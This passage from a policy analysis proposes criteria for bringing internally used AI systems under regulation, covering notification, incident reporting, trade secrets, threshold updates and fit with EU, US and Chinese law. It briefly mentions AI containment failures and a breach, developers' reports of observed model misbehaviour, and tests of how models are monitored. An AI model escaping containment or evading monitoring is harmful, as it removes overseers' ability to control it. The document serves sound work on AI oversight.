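| Case B | (d) | (d) | Notification, failure tests and practice without the AI |
| Case C | (b), (c), (e) | (b), (c), (e) | Notification, a risk assessment and research figures |
| University lab | (c), (e) | None | None |
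| 20-person firm | (c) | None | None |
| Heating controller | (d) | None | None |

If the firm in Case C used as much computing for research in a year as it did to train its current model, its agents' 40% share would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, twelve times the limit in (e).

The controls would come back into scope if they changed. The small firm would meet criterion (a) if it used AI to rank job applicants. The heating software would meet (d) if a supplier ran it remotely for 60,000 homes and one faulty update could shut off the heating in all of them. A university consortium with 1,000 chips could meet (e) if agents directed all of its AI research, but it would only have to submit a notification and a few figures.

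These criteria would miss some risky systems, such as the chlorine-dosing software of a water company with 20,000 customers, which falls below the threshold in (d). A lower threshold for health hazards might be justified, but it would also cover many more small operators. Transport is not on the list because it needs a different measure, since a train crash can kill hundreds of people without cutting off a service.

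### Separating coverage from burden

A legislature is likely to draw the scope too narrowly if coverage immediately brings expensive duties. Under this proposal, an organisation that met (b), (c), (d) or (e) would at first only have to notify the authorities and report serious incidents. In its notice, it would list any general-purpose model it had trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whether or not it planned to release the model. For infrastructure, it would state what the system controls and how many customers depend on it.

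Heavier duties would depend on which trigger applied. An employer covered by (a) would give applicants notices and explanations, but would not have to test its screening tool against cyberattacks. A utility covered by (d) would test its system under unusual conditions and have its operators practise running the network without the AI.

A developer covered by (b) or (c) would have to assess a model's risks before using it extensively. Delaney and colleagues recommend a report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use. The report would include evidence on the model's ability to do AI research, its permissions, any misbehaviour the developer has observed, and tests of how the model is monitored. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

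A developer covered by (e) would also tell officials the percentage of its research computing that AI directs and how many of the experiments a person reviews.

Legislators could start by requiring notification and add further requirements later. This makes sense while experts disagree so widely about the size of the risk, but notification alone would not stop a company from using a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of requirements, from disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to continuous inspections like those at nuclear plants, but they do not endorse any particular level.

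Incident reporting should apply from the beginning. After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by the ability to investigate. The draft clause would have required OpenAI to report the July breach whether or not it planned to sell the prototype.

### Research and trade secrets

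Wider coverage could discourage useful experiments, but the amended clause excludes most academic work, which is too small to qualify. The clause covers safety research at large developers because it has no exemption for "research", a word that the firm in Case C would also use. Any delay should be small, since one notice could cover a whole research programme and nobody would need permission to start an experiment. The concern about discouraging experiments would be much stronger if a later law required approval for each one.

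Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company publicly reported a large shift of computing towards internal use, rivals could speed up their own automated research in response. They would give such figures only to regulators or trusted third parties. Delaney and colleagues would put safeguards against malicious insiders in a confidential annex, since a public description could help an employee evade them.

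Security matters as much as competition. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for addressing risks throughout a model's development, but acknowledges that transparency sometimes makes a model less secure. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* calls for both more oversight of private systems and protection from rivals, hackers and hostile states. A government database of unreleased models would attract spies, so officials should collect only what they need, perhaps asking for ranges rather than exact figures, and inspect the most sensitive evidence at the company instead of keeping copies.

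### Relocation, ageing thresholds and verification

Some AI developers might move their work to another country, which a utility can't do because its power lines stay where its customers are. But moving a data centre and hundreds of researchers would cost far more than sending a notice. Developers would have more reason to move under a law like SB 27, which would limit the research itself. A developer with no staff, servers or customers in a country could still escape that country's law unless governments agreed to prevent it.

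Every number in the clause will become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company thresholds to need changing less often than compute thresholds, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology. Spending figures will still need updating. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a company could buy for $240 million in 2030 what costs $1 billion in 2026.

Cheaper computing will bring ordinary companies above compute thresholds that only a few developers reach today. A regulator should therefore be able to raise or lower each threshold after publishing its reasons. The thresholds could also expire after three years unless the regulator renewed them, which would force it to review them.

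Kwon and Casper describe a trade-off in verification: criteria based on what a system does target the right systems but depend on what companies report about themselves, while mechanical thresholds are easier to check but may cover the wrong systems. The draft clause uses both kinds. Spending appears in audited accounts, large training runs produce electricity and chip bills, and a utility knows how many customers it has. Access-control systems record permissions, though inspectors would need technical skill to interpret the records. The hardest criterion to verify is whether a person or an agent really chose an experiment, and officials would depend heavily on company logs and on employees willing to contradict those logs.

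Penalties have to work against companies that sell nothing. One of Kwon and Casper's options is to restrict a developer's releases until it complies with its internal duties. This could work well against OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would not affect the firm in Case A if that firm had no other AI. Another option, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal system, would apply whether or not the company had customers.

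### Fitting the clause to EU, US and Chinese law

In the EU, the clause would require amending the AI Act. Annex III already contains most of (a). For (b) and (c), legislators could extend Article 2(1)(a) to general-purpose models that a provider puts into service for its own use, which would settle the dispute over Recital 97. They should also specify that use by staff in the Union counts wherever the servers are. A spending threshold would be unfamiliar, because the Act attaches duties to models and systems, but it could be a second way to identify providers.

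For (d), the infrastructure entry in Annex III would need to cover systems whose failure endangers people, as Article 6(1b) does, without being limited to the Commission's narrower list of safety functions. For (e), the two research exemptions would have to stop applying above the compute limit. The Commission can update the Act's threshold for systemic risk on its own, but only the EU's legislators can rewrite Article 2.

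The whole clause would not fit easily into any single US statute. Colorado and California already have versions of (a). Legislators could add triggers (b), (c) and (e) to the state frontier laws if they replaced the revenue threshold with one based on spending and defined "extensively". California may soon have a chance to do this, because the bill AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, according to Mowshowitz. If Congress passed H.R. 9925 with its pre-emption clause, these triggers would have to go into federal law instead. Trigger (d) belongs in the federal reliability standards for the main grid and in state utility regulators' rules for local power lines.

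CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope look minor but have often blocked legislation. Leaving scope undefined also causes problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Blocking releases has no effect on a company that never intends to release its model. If thresholds were published, developers would at least know whether their systems were covered.

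In China, the Personal Information Protection Law already has a version of (a). Removing the exemption for in-house use from the Interim Measures would be a poor way to add the rest, because it would impose rules about public content on every company that uses generative AI internally. The AI ethics measures are a better place for (c) and (e). A numerical threshold would require a developer to notify officials even if it had decided its research posed no relevant risk. The regulations on critical information infrastructure could include (d), with an added duty to test how a model behaves under unusual demand.

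Trigger (b) would be new to China, but the comprehensive AI law that officials are preparing could include it. $1 billion is about 7 billion yuan, but the right figure might be lower if Chinese developers can train comparable models for less.
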